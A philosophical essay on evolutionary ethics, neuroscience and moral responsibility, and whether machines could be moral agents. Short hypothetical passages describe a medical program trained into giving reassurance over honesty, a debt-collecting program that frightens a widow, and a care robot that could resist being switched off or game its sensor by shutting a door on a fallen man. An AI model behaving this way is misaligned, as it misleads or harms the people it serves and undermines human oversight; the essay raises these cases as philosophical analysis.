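Reviewing *Natural Ethical Facts* in 2003, Levy granted that the modern-history theory avoids some of the worst results of earlier evolutionary ethics. If whatever spreads a person's genes were right, rape might sometimes count as justified. Casebeer can instead point to the importance of sociability for human flourishing. But Levy argued that betrayal has also been advantageous under some conditions, citing the biologist Robert Trivers, who thought that animals, including humans, probably have mechanisms for spotting opportunities to cheat and for exaggerating their own reliability. These dispositions seem to qualify as proper functions no less than honesty does.

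Levy's other example is conflict between groups. People may need close relationships to flourish, but nobody can have them with everyone. A group whose members treat one another well could still prosper by enslaving or killing its neighbours, and selection may have favoured people who were good both at treating their own group well and at attacking others.

Casebeer discusses John, a contractor who moves to a new city every few years and wonders whether to make many casual friends or a few close ones. Casebeer advises a few close ones, partly because our ancestors lived in small groups of relatives and our social capacities probably developed to suit that life. But if those groups often fought each other, the same history could also have left us with a capacity for hating outsiders. Casebeer therefore needs a reason beyond evolutionary origin to encourage close friendship but not hatred of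 outsiders.

One possible reason is that only recent selection counts. The political scientist Larry Arnhart included war in a list of twenty natural human desires, and Casebeer objects that a desire can be universal without being functional today. Hatred of one's neighbours might have been useful a million years ago and useless now. But raids and conquests continued well into recorded history, and some conquerors left many descendants. To know whether recent selection has favoured or opposed cruelty to outsiders, we would need evidence of how it affected survival and reproduction over the relevant period, and Casebeer doesn't provide any.

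He also suggests what to do when functions conflict. He imagines creatures called boojums, which evolved straws for sucking up protein. When the protein began to form balls, boojums evolved mouths as well, and some now have straws that no longer work. They can put up with this, change their surroundings, or change their bodies or desires. Similarly, people with a cruel streak can train themselves out of it or set up courts and police to restrain it. This explains how people might resolve a conflict between cruelty and sympathy, but not which of the two should give way, since a warlord could resolve it by training himself out of pity.

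Casebeer's best reply is that cruelty makes it harder to function well overall, because people need others for almost everything they do. That is plausible within a group. But a people could live comfortably for centuries by raiding their neighbours for slaves, being kind to one another while the slaves do the work. Casebeer says it doesn't matter whether each person should care only about their own functioning or about everyone's, since humans function best by helping others function well. Here it does matter, because the theory may allow the raids if the raiders need consider only their own functioning, but rules them out if the slaves' functioning counts equally. That it counts equally is a good moral premise, but Casebeer would have to add it, because no fact about selection establishes it.

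Philip Kitcher raised a related objection in 1999 to attempts to base the human good on human nature. He argued that people change their environment to encourage the capacities they already value, rather than valuing whatever capacities brought success in some past environment. Casebeer answers that people make such changes for functional reasons too. Someone with asthma might move into a chamber of pure oxygen to help their lungs, even though it dries out their skin. That answer is reasonable when the same person gets both the benefit and the harm, but it doesn't help with the raiders, who would lose by freeing their slaves.

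Levy also complained that Casebeer gives few examples of functions and doesn't show how our recent past determines what they are. He called the chapters on function "a promissory note, not an account". Miller, reviewing the book in 2005, also found it often suggestive but frequently short of detailed argument. The slave-raiding case suggests that more biological detail would not be enough, because even a complete record of human evolution would not settle whose functioning matters.

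Casebeer also makes a more modest claim, that science can show when a moral theory asks too much of people. He thinks Kant wanted people to reason without any influence from emotion. But EVR made disastrous decisions after losing much of his normal emotional response, and Casebeer infers that Kant's ideal is both undesirable and out of reach for a normal brain. Some scholars would dispute this reading of Kant. Still, if nobody has a duty to do the impossible, facts about what people can do bear on what we can reasonably demand of them.

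### Whether neuroscience can discredit moral intuitions

Casebeer treats a history of selection as something that can give a disposition moral authority. The philosopher Peter Singer, by contrast, thinks that such a history can be a reason to distrust our moral reactions. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), he used Joshua Greene's brain scans to argue against the common view that it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. For most of human history, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Singer suggests that we therefore evolved a strong emotional reaction against this sort of violence, but not against pulling a lever. He sees no moral importance in whether a way of killing was available to our remote ancestors. Greene argued along similar lines in 2008. The simplest version of the argument is:

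1. People judge that pushing the man is wrong because they are reacting to close physical contact.
2. Close physical contact makes no moral difference.
3. So their judgment is not good evidence that pushing him is wrong.

Selim Berker replied in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009) that the argument depends on its second premise, which is a moral claim and not a finding from brain scans. If we already know that contact is morally irrelevant, we can discount reactions to contact without knowing which part of the brain produces them.

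Berker also doubted the first premise. He used a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but the turntable will crush a bystander. You have to push, and the victim is nearby, yet many people think it is permissible. Greene's team found in another 2009 study that about 31% of people approved of pushing the man by hand, and about 63% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Contact evidently affects people's answers, but over a third still rejected the sacrifice without it.

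The trapdoor experiment supports Berker in one respect, because it needed only a questionnaire. But it also shows why facts about psychology can matter, since people often don't know what they are reacting to. If researchers found that jurors gave longer sentences to black defendants than to white ones for identical crimes, this would discredit the sentences, even if the jurors sincerely thought they were considering only the crime. Greene has since defended this kind of argument, which combines a surprising fact with a moral premise that almost everyone accepts. It works well for the jurors because almost everyone agrees that race is irrelevant. The footbridge case is harder, because many philosophers think pushing the man is wrong because it uses his body as a tool, which the trapdoor also does.

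Singer's evolutionary argument also casts doubt on more than he intends. Selection presumably influenced our feeling that five deaths are worse than one, as well as our horror of pushing. In 2012 Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek replied that selection would not have favoured equal concern for strangers, so people must have reached that principle by reasoning. They may be right about selection, which would be a further problem for Casebeer. But people have also reached many false conclusions by reasoning, so Singer still has to defend the principle itself.

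### Functions that come from design or training

Natural selection did not produce thermostats or computer programs, so they have no proper functions of the kind hearts have. Casebeer says that Cummins's account, which ignores history, is very useful for engineers designing systems. He also follows Ruth Millikan in recognising derived functions. An object has a derived function if something with a proper function produced it as a means of performing that function. A bee's dance, which directs other bees to nectar, has a derived function, and so would a hammer reshaped to hold doors open. Any implication for machines that make moral decisions is an inference from his remarks.

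If a company builds a program to collect debts, the program's derived function is to get people to pay. If a machine ought to do whatever serves its function, the program ought to frighten a widow into paying money she doesn't owe, if that works. Casebeer could avoid this result by judging the program by its effects on how well people function. But then the program's own function would no longer determine what it ought to do, and the theory would apply quite differently to machines than to people.

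Engineers might design a program to give honest medical advice but train it on ratings from people who prefer reassuring answers. The training would then strengthen connections that produce reassurance. By Wright's analysis, reassuring people is the function of those connections, whatever the engineers intended, because that is why they are there. Millikan's definition gives a less clear answer, because it requires the connections to be copies of earlier ones, and adjusting the weights in a single network isn't obviously copying. Neither definition settles what the program should do, because a patient with a suspicious lump needs honest advice even if the program's function is to reassure her.

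## Whether a brain mechanism can be a responsible agent

Even a correct theory of right and wrong, which Casebeer hoped to draw from biology, would not tell us when it is fair to blame someone for doing wrong. Some people think neuroscience shows that it never is. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Neural events cause everything people do.
2. Nobody is responsible for what neural events cause.
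3. So nobody is responsible for anything they do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep responsibility has to reject one of them. Libertarians about free will reject the first because they deny that earlier events settle what a free person chooses. Compatibilists accept that brains cause acts but reject the second because they think people can be responsible for acts with the right kind of neural cause. Hard determinists accept both. *Mechanical Choices* quotes the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who thinks we should always treat criminals as unable to have acted otherwise.

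Nobody has found anything in the brain that breaks the laws of physics, so the first premise is hard to deny. In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004), Joshua Greene and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen point out that chance wouldn't help the libertarian either. In their example, a diner whose choice of soup over salad depended on random subatomic events would have chosen randomly, not freely.

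The second premise is easier to doubt, but there is an argument for it. Your genes and experiences made your brain what it is, and their causes go back to before you were born. You didn't control those causes or the laws of nature, so it can seem unfair to blame you for the results.

### Greene and Cohen's prediction

Greene and Cohen illustrate this argument with the story of Mr Puppet, who murders someone during a drug deal. At his trial, a scientist testifies that he chose all of Mr Puppet's genes and scripted every important event in his life to produce a criminal. The method works on 95% of the people he designs. Mr Puppet is as rational as other murderers, so a court would convict him, but Greene and Cohen expect most people to find that unfair. They argue that he differs from the rest of us only in that someone planned the forces that made him what he is.

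Greene and Cohen don't think this conflicts with the law as written. Courts ask whether a defendant was capable of acting rationally, and brain research is unlikely to show that people in general lack this capacity. The legal scholar Stephen Morse says that an action is not excused just because it had a cause, and Greene and Cohen agree that this is the legal position. But they think the public supports punishment because it believes in a self that is separate from the brain and could have chosen differently. They predict that people will lose this belief as neuroscientists show in detail how brains make decisions. People would then give up retribution, which is punishment because the offender deserves it, and punish only to deter crime and restrain dangerous people.

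*The Big Minority View* treats the popular idea of free will as the foundation of criminal justice, but *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* denies that it is.

Evidence is mixed for the prediction that explaining behaviour by the brain reduces blame and punishment. *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes* describes a study in which people read a short text that explained behaviour by the brain and rejected free will. For a man who had beaten someone to death, they recommended a sentence half as long as a control group did. A later series of similar studies found no effect on blame or punishment. *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* reports that some theorists had feared longer sentences, because a biological explanation can make an offender seem permanently dangerous.

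People's intuitions also seem less consistently libertarian than Greene and Cohen suppose. In 2007, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens. Asked in general terms, 86% of participants said nobody there could be fully morally responsible. But when the researchers described a man in that universe who killed his wife and children, 72% said he was fully morally responsible. A vivid description of a crime may therefore strengthen blame that a vivid description of the brain might weaken.

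Patricia Churchland argues that responsibility never required uncaused choice. She follows Hume, who argued that a choice unconnected to a person's character, desires or beliefs would hardly be that person's choice. If she threw her phone out of the window with no wish or reason to, nobody would call it a good example of free action. Her example is President Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima. He read intelligence reports, weighed the options and acted on his beliefs and fears. Historians disagree about whether he was right, but they all hold him responsible.

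Hume's argument is a convincing objection to libertarians, since removing the causes of a choice doesn't give anyone more control over it. But it shows only that an uncaused choice would not have made Truman more responsible, not that he was responsible. Mr Puppet also acted on his own beliefs and desires, so compatibilists still have to explain which causes leave a person responsible.

### Libet's clock and Schurger's noise

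Someone could accept that choices have causes and still worry that conscious decisions aren't among those causes. The best-known evidence comes from the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked students to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. The students watched a spot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where it had been when they first felt the wish to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes voluntary movement. To measure it, the researchers averaged recordings from 40 movements at a time.

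*Do We Have Free Will?* (Libet, 1999) gives the usual figures for spontaneous movements. The readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before muscle activity, and people placed their wish to move about 200 milliseconds before that muscle activity. When they used the same clock to time a weak pulse to the skin, they placed the pulse about 50 milliseconds too early, so Libet corrected the time of the wish to 150 milliseconds before the movement. On these figures, the brain activity started about 400 milliseconds before the conscious wish.

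Libet concluded that the brain starts voluntary acts unconsciously, but that people can consciously veto them in the last tenth of a second or so. He also proposed that the veto need not result from earlier unconscious processes. One of his reasons was that we don't hold people responsible for acts they had no chance to control consciously. That may explain why someone would want such a veto to exist, but it isn't evidence that it does. Churchland similarly criticizes philosophers who argue that choices must be uncaused because we hold people responsible for them.

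The experiment also had a problem with selection. Libet's equipment stored brain activity only when the muscle moved, so he never saw what happened when similar activity built up and no movement followed. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argued that such build-ups happen all the time. Their model is a leaky accumulator, which we can write as

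$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

Here $x$ is the level of activity, $I$ is a weak, steady push towards moving, $k$ is the rate at which activity leaks away, and $\Delta t$ is a short time step. The last term adds random noise of size $c$, with a new random number $\xi$ at each step. A movement starts when $x$ crosses a threshold. For example, if $I$ is 0.1 and $k$ is 0.5, the push and the leak balance when $x$ is 0.2. If the threshold is 0.3, the person moves only when noise raises $x$ above it.

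Because each step starts from the previous level, the activity drifts up and down gradually. If we look only at the moments before a crossing, we find a gradual rise on average. Similarly, records from the days before a river floods show the water rising, even if most rises never cause a flood.

Schurger and colleagues set the model's parameters to fit how long people waited before moving. They then used the same parameters to predict the shape of the readiness potential from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement, and the prediction matched closely ($r^2 = 0.96$). In a second experiment, an unpredictable click sometimes told people to press a button immediately. When the click came, the voltage had already drifted further in the direction of a readiness potential in trials with the fastest third of responses than in those with the slowest third. The participants couldn't have been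 preparing for a click they didn't expect, so this suggests their activity happened to be near the threshold.

On this model, the decision to move comes when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Participants reported feeling the urge 152 milliseconds before the movement on average, so the long gap that Libet found between decision and awareness disappears. Schurger and colleagues say only that the readiness potential could reflect random fluctuations, and *Probing for intentions*, a 2025 study, calls its role in starting actions contested. *Free Will and Neuroscience* adds that the build-up would still come before awareness. The model therefore removes the best evidence that the brain has decided long before the person knows, but it doesn't show that the conscious urge causes anything.

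A bigger limitation is that people have no reason to flex a wrist now instead of half a second later. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with ones that mattered. People pressed a button to pick one of two charities, and in some trials their choice could decide which received \$1,000. In others, both charities got the same amount whatever people chose. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the ones that mattered, which are more like the acts we praise and blame.

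### Reasons-responsiveness

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most detailed compatibilist account of the right kind of cause in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They build on a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose Jones plans to shoot Smith, and a surgeon has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make him do it if he shows any sign of changing his mind. Jones never wavers, so the device does nothing and he shoots Smith for his own reasons. He could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he still seems responsible. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility depends on the process that actually produced the act, which they call the mechanism, and on how that process would have responded to different reasons.

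Their account has two main conditions. The mechanism must be the agent's own, and it must be moderately responsive to reasons. To state the second condition exactly, let $S_M$ be the possible situations in which the same mechanism $M$ operates and the agent has sufficient reason to act differently. Let $r(s)$ be 1 if the agent recognises that reason in situation $s$, and let $a(s)$ be 1 if the agent acts on it. Responsiveness then has two parts:

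- **Receptivity.** The situations in which $r(s)=1$ must form a pattern that an outsider could understand, and some of the reasons must be moral ones. A driver who sees a \$1,000 fine as a reason not to block a fire exit, but not a \$2,000 fine, fails this test.
- **Reactivity.** There must be at least one situation in which the agent recognises the reason and acts on it:

$$\exists s \in S_M:\; r(s)=1 \text{ and } a(s)=1$$

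Fischer and Ravizza require little reactivity because they think someone who can act on one sufficient reason to do otherwise can act on any such reason.

People make a mechanism their own by coming to see that their choices affect the world and that others can fairly praise or blame them for those choices. They must base this view on appropriate evidence, as children do when they learn from how adults respond to their actions.

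If this account is right, the premise that nobody is responsible for what neural events cause is false. A brain can obey the laws of physics and still produce a different act when the reasons are different. On this account, Mr Puppet is presumably responsible too, and Fischer has accepted that a person can be responsible even if someone else designed them before birth. Anyone who finds that unacceptable will think the account leaves something out.

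Addiction is a harder test of the account. In 1994, Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave some patients in treatment for cocaine addiction vouchers for each cocaine-free urine sample. These patients' longest run without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6 weeks for patients who got the same treatment without vouchers. So at least some addicted people can act on reasons to stop. But responding to vouchers in a clinic doesn't show that someone could resist on a bad night at home. The philosopher Joshua May, in Voices in Bioethics' *Neuroethics & Agency*, says that control in addiction varies between people and even with the time of day.

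Alfred Mele illustrates the same difficulty more clearly with an agoraphobic man who is so afraid of going out that he misses his daughter's wedding, though he would leave if the house were on fire. He is reactive by the definition above, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza can say that a fire would set off a different mechanism, but unless they have an independent way to tell mechanisms apart, they could say this whenever their account gives an unwelcome result.

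In 2003, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a brain tumour that changed the conduct of a 40-year-old teacher. He began to collect child pornography and made sexual advances to his stepdaughter. He knew this was wrong and hid it, but he propositioned staff at a treatment programme even though expulsion meant prison. Surgeons then removed a large tumour from his orbitofrontal cortex, and the behaviour stopped. It returned some months later, when the tumour had grown back.

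His secrecy suggests that he recognised reasons against what he was doing and acted on some of them, so he may have been responsive enough on Fischer and Ravizza's account. Ownership is a better ground for excusing him, because the tumour had recently changed how he made decisions. May discusses a similar man, Kevin, who downloaded child pornography at home but not at work after surgeons removed part of his brain to treat epilepsy. The judge was not convinced that Kevin had lost control completely, and the difference between his behaviour at home and at work was better evidence of how much control he had than the surgery was.

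Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can impair the ability to act on reasons while leaving the ability to recognise them intact. EVR recognised reasons well in a test, and in 1997 Bechara's team found that some patients with this damage could say which decks of cards were bad but still drew from them. Yet such patients did well when the losses came early in the game, so they can act on some reasons to do otherwise. This counts against the idea that someone who can act on one sufficient reason can act on any. It seems better to treat reactivity, the ability to act on reasons, as a matter of degree. David Brink and Dana Nelkin have argued that responsibility requires more reactivity than Fischer and Ravizza think it does. EVR would then be less to blame for his ruinous decisions than a healthy man who made the same ones, though not exempt.

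### Control without consciousness

Reasons can also affect what people do without conscious deliberation. Some philosophers and psychologists think this threatens responsibility, because trivial features of a situation seem to influence behavior without people noticing. In 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. Of 16 people who found one, 14 helped a woman pick up papers she had dropped, compared with 1 of 25 who found nothing. Later attempts to repeat this result failed.

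Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland replied in 2009 that control doesn't have to be conscious. A driver talking to a passenger may brake for a child before thinking about it, because years of practice have made her sensitive to children near roads. People also keep long-term goals and hold back rude remarks without attending to either. Suhler and Churchland argue that unconscious control is real control, so people can be responsible for the acts it produces. They also doubt that small influences on minor acts like picking up papers show much about acts with serious consequences.

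This is more plausible than Libet's view that responsibility requires the possibility of conscious control at the last moment. Libet mentions people having epileptic seizures, whom nobody blames for their movements. But the driver and someone having a seizure differ in more than consciousness. The driver's braking was unconscious but still responded to reasons, because the driver would not have braked for a plastic bag. Someone having a seizure would make the same movements whoever was standing nearby.

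Churchland had already suggested in her 2005 chapter that neuroscientists might describe control by measuring many features of a brain, such as dopamine levels and the connections between the amygdala and the frontal lobes, and treating each as one dimension of a space. Each brain is then a point in that space, and brains that are in control fall within a large region with fuzzy edges. People can be in control in many different ways, and someone near the edge may drift out of the region and back as their hormone levels change.

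Researchers would have to decide from people's conduct who is in control before they could find the edge of this region. Greene and Cohen make the same point about rationality: neuroscientists can tell that a structure matters for rational judgment only by linking it to rational behaviour. A map of the region might help a doctor explain why a patient has lost control, or predict that he will, but it would not show how far someone has to be from the centre before we should excuse them.

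### Resentment and gratitude

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson started from our everyday reactions to one another. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you resent them only for the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness respond to the goodwill or ill will that people show us. We suspend these attitudes when we learn that someone slipped. We also suspend them toward small children and people who are seriously deranged, whom we may see instead as people to manage or treat. Strawson thought that holding people responsible consists in these attitudes and practices, and so needs no theory of uncaused choice to justify it.

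Discovering that neural events cause all conduct would not show that everyone slipped or that everyone is deranged. Strawson also doubted that people could give up these attitudes altogether, and thought that if they had the choice, they should consider what human life would lose without them. Greene and Cohen partly agree. They compare our belief in free will with our sense that space is flat, which works for finding our way round a shop but not for launching a spacecraft. They want the detached view only for special purposes, such as writing criminal law or deciding whether to execute someone.

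But a widespread practice can still be unfair. Churchland mentions that people once explained insanity as possession by demons. If responsibility were whatever our practices treat as responsibility, nobody could have been wrong to blame the insane. Strawson's followers can reply that people correct such practices from within, by noticing that an insane person's violence doesn't express the ill will that resentment assumes. That seems right, but it makes facts about the mind relevant to responsibility again.

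Gogoshin (2021) argues in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that our practice of blaming people trains them to behave well and requires only that they be sensitive to approval and disapproval. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move because he wants to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment stings, which gives him a reason to keep promises in future, but avoiding that sting isn't why he should have kept this one. Gogoshin may be right about what blame reliably changes, but the account is less convincing about what people blame each other for. The friend's resentment would probably vanish if he learned that the man had spent the afternoon in hospital with his son, even though the man would still have failed to help him.

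### Persons and their brains

Patricia Churchland wrote in a 2005 chapter that the brain alone makes choices, and DeMoss calls brains morally excellent. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) that such statements make no sense. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that only a human being, or something that behaves like one, can think, decide or judge. Saying that a brain decides ascribes to a part what only the whole can do, which they call the mereological fallacy. An aeroplane can't fly without its engines, but it is the aeroplane that flies. They regard the fallacy as a confusion about concepts, so they think no experiment could show that brains decide.

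Daniel Dennett replied that scientists often stretch ordinary words usefully. When they say that part of the brain "compares" two signals, they mean that it does a simpler job that helps to explain how a person compares two things, such as prices. Whether this is nonsense depends on how well the explanation works, and people have long said that chess computers "consider" moves, which has confused no one. This is a good defence of much neuroscience, but it works less well for moral words such as "apologise", because no part of the brain makes a simpler apology that helps to explain how a person apologises.

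A naturalist can therefore accept that persons are the responsible agents and that brain mechanisms explain how they can be responsible. But this doesn't answer the argument against responsibility. Its first premise is that neural events cause what people do, which doesn't require brains to decide anything, so we could still ask whether it is fair to blame the person.

### What an answerable agent needs besides classification

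Guarini's networks can classify a killing as unacceptable, but nobody would resent a network for misclassifying one. The classification affects nothing else the network does. An answerable agent has to be able to stop itself because it recognises that an act would be wrong, even when it is tired, tempted or expects to get away with it. Automatically stopping whenever an act is labelled "wrong" would not be enough either. Someone who has promised to meet a friend should normally go, but should stop on the way to help an injured cyclist. The agent therefore has to weigh reasons by their strength and respond to new ones as they arise.

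Blame also requires the person blamed to understand it and respond. The man who watched the match can understand that his friend is complaining about a broken promise and not just making an unpleasant noise. He can say why he did it, admit that this was a poor excuse, and help with the next move. To do this, he has to remember the act as his own and see it from his friend's side. A dog that cringes when its owner shouts may do none of these things.

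Neuroscientists could in principle explain all these abilities, and network models might reproduce some of them. But an account of answerability also has to specify how much of each ability a person needs before blame is fair. Churchland bases punishment on society's need for civil behaviour, which may explain why people punish at all. But that need alone could justify punishing anyone whose punishment would deter others, including someone who could hardly have helped what he did. A test might show that a shoplifter has less self-control than 90% of adults, but neither it nor a more precise test would show whether she deserves full blame, half of it or none.

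## The argument from brains to artificial moral agents

No single nerve cell can keep a promise or accept blame, but a person made of such cells can do both. If people owe these abilities to the way their cells work together, other parts that worked together in the same way might provide them too. The argument that a machine could really be a moral agent goes like this:

1. Anything with certain capacities, such as recognising moral reasons, acting on them and understanding blame, is a moral agent.
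2. In humans, networks of nerve cells realise these capacities.
3. The networks do this because of their organisation, not their material.
4. So a machine with the same organisation would be a moral agent.

If $O(x)$ means that $x$ has the organisation, $C(x)$ that it has the capacities and $M(x)$ that it is a moral agent, the core of the argument is

$$O(x)\rightarrow C(x),\quad C(x)\rightarrow M(x)\;\;\vdash\;\; O(x)\rightarrow M(x)$$

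This argument is valid. The second premise isn't part of its core, but brains are the only networks known to have these capacities, so they are the main evidence for the third premise. The conclusion is conditional, so it could be true even if nobody ever built such a machine. Semler's *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) and Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) both conclude that machines could be moral agents but that none was yet. They disagree about how much was missing. Gudmunsen thinks many artificial systems already have states that work as beliefs and intentions do, while Semler denies that existing systems have any mental states.

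"The same organisation" can be defined narrowly or broadly. An artificial network copies something like a brain's weighted connections but not its chemistry. If organisation means only the connections, engineers can already copy some of it, but it is doubtful that connections alone give people their moral capacities. If it also includes every chemical that changes how a cell responds, the third premise is much more plausible, but no machine comes close to having that organisation.

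Semler uses a thought experiment to defend the idea that material doesn't matter. She imagines TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks English and gets along with people, and asks whether it would matter if TJ's brain turned out to be made of gummy worms. She also points out that we attribute mental states to other animals, and that human brains can change how they carry out a function. But human and animal brains both use nerve cells, so these examples are weak evidence about silicon.

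A better argument starts with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's nerve cells one at a time with tiny devices that send the same signals at the same moments. Her muscles would get the same commands throughout, so she would apologise for the same things and give the same reasons. It would be strange if she stopped being answerable for her actions when the surgeons reached a particular cell. David Chalmers used a similar case in 1995 to argue that her experiences would stay the same too, a more controversial claim.

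John Searle accepted part of this. In a 1980 passage that Gudmunsen reprints, he says that a man-made machine could think if it duplicated the causes of thought in a brain, but that running the right program would never be enough by itself. A computer simulation of a heart, for example, does not pump blood as an artificial heart does. But a computer that simulates someone doing arithmetic does the sum. Working out which of two patients needs help first seems more like arithmetic than like pumping blood. It is less clear whether caring about the patients is more like arithmetic or like pumping blood.

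### Sharkey's objection from biology

In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?* (2017), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey thinks robots fall short because they don't care about anything. She relies on Patricia Churchland's view that morality grew out of mammals' care for their own bodies and their young. A robot has no such care to extend to others. It would feel no pain or anxiety if someone removed one of its wheels, and Sharkey says engineers could only program it to behave as if it cared.

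The philosopher John Danaher replied to a second paper in which she makes the same case, *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017). In a blog post, Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, reconstructs her argument roughly like this:

1. Explicit moral agency requires emotions such as empathy, guilt and resentment.
2. Only something made of living, biological material can have these emotions.
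3. Robots can't be made of such material.
4. So robots can't have explicit moral agency.

Danaher sees no reason to accept the second premise. Living things are very complicated biochemical machines, and he compares the idea that only they can have emotions to the old belief in a vital force. He thinks biology is a distraction and Sharkey's real concern is the emotions themselves. Since she emphasises feeling pain, guilt and regret, he concludes that her argument is really about whether robots could be conscious.

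He is right that someone who appeals to biology has to say what living material contributes. But he makes Sharkey's claim stronger than it needs to be. In the first paper she admits that it is difficult to rule out a future robot that people train or raise to be moral, and says only that there are reasons to doubt it. One is that all the creatures we know to have moral concern have bodies they need to protect. Another is that she had seen no robot with a good general understanding of right and wrong. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, though the second depends on what engineers had built by 2017.

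Prairie voles can bond without working oxytocin receptors, so Churchland's biology supports Sharkey's argument less than it once did. This finding is far from showing that a machine could become attached to anyone, but it suggests looking at what attachment does as well as the chemicals involved.

### Whether a machine could care

Caring has several functions in an animal. It leads a mother rat to notice when a pup has strayed from the nest, to leave her food to fetch it, and to keep doing this even at some loss to herself. A machine might have a state with the same functions, whether or not it felt anything.

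Antonio Damasio, whose theory of bodily signals helped explain EVR's bad decisions, thinks feelings come from the effort to stay alive. *only what is alive can be conscious*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his view that feelings are positive and negative signals about how well an organism is surviving and flourishing, and that emotions develop from them. In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building machines with an artificial form of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps things like its temperature within safe limits. They suggested using soft materials with built-in sensors, so that the machines would be vulnerable to damage and able to detect it.

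A robot like this might well try to stop someone from taking its wheel. But looking after itself wouldn't make it look after anyone else. We can see the difference in a home-care robot that tries to keep the following total as low as possible:

$$D = s + w\,o$$

Here $s$ is how far the robot is from its own safe state, $o$ is how far the person it looks after is from theirs, and $w$ is how much the person's state affects the robot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the battery is low, so $s$ is 0.3, and an old man has fallen, so $o$ is 0.5. If the robot recharges first, $s$ falls to 0 and $o$ stays at 0.5, for a total of $0.5w$. If it helps him first, $s$ rises to 0.6 and $o$ falls to 0.1, for a total of $0.6 + 0.1w$. The robot chooses the lower total, so it helps first only if $w$ is above 1.5. If $w$ is 0, it recharges first even when it detects that he is on the floor.

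Artificial homeostasis supplies $s$, but $w$ corresponds to the further step in Churchland's account, from "me" to "me and mine". A robot with $s$ but not $w$ could be worse than one with neither, since it would have a motive to resist anyone who wanted to switch it off. Naoto Yoshida and Man tested something like this step in 2024 with simulated agents that had to keep their internal states in balance. Helpful behaviour emerged only when a partner's distress directly affected the agent's own state, not when the agent merely observed that distress.

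These were very simple simulations, and the formula doesn't distinguish the old man's condition from the robot's measurement of it. If the robot measures his condition with a microphone that picks up groans, it could lower $o$ by closing the door. People do similar things, such as crossing the road to avoid a beggar, but someone who cares about the man knows that closing the door leaves him on the floor. The robot would have to keep track of his condition when it couldn't hear him, and treat that condition as what matters.

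Engineers might manage this, and the robot would then have a state that functioned much as caring does. Sharkey could still object that the robot behaves as if it cared only because people designed it to, but prairie voles didn't choose their brain chemistry either. If something is still missing, feeling is the most likely candidate.

### Whether a moral agent must be conscious

Philosophers call a state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. They distinguish this from access consciousness, which requires only that information be available for uses such as memory and reasoning. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, assumes that a moral agent needs access consciousness. The dispute is about whether it must also be phenomenally conscious.

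Himma argued in 2009 that moral agency requires consciousness, because the standard conditions for it, including deliberation and understanding, all presuppose consciousness. If so, whether a machine could be a moral agent depends on whether it could be conscious. Carissa Véliz reached a similar conclusion in "Moral zombies" (2021). She thinks algorithms are rather like philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. She argues that something that has never felt pain can't understand what it means to hurt someone, and that it can't value anything either, so it can't act for moral reasons.

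The four-step argument could still hold even if Himma and Véliz are right. If a brain's organisation also makes it conscious, a machine with the same organisation would be conscious too, as Chalmers thinks the woman with the replaced cells would be. Himma and Véliz's view is a bigger problem for machines that copy only part of the organisation, because engineers might reproduce what lets people reason about harm but leave out, perhaps unknowingly, what lets them feel pain.

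Semler, whose doctorate Véliz co-supervised, argues that even this machine could be a moral agent. She takes four capacities that moral agency requires and tries to show that none of them needs consciousness.

Semler starts with action. On the standard view, people act intentionally when beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do in the right way. In her example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport when she goes there, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. It is harder to show that desires can also lack feeling. Semler says that Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting, and that Thea's further desire to share her knowledge needn't have a feeling either. This shows that people can have some desires they don't feel, but it is weaker evidence that something that had never felt anything could have desires.

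The next capacity is having moral concepts, which Semler says requires using them accurately and flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. We know one aspect of the concept of pain only from feeling pain, but we also think about other people's pain without feeling it. Raffaele Rodogno objects, using the example of a blind woman who has a device that identifies colours. He thinks she can't fully grasp why some colours seem calming, and that something without moral emotions can't fully grasp "wrong" either. Semler replies that the woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why it does, so it would be too strict to say she has no concept of colour.

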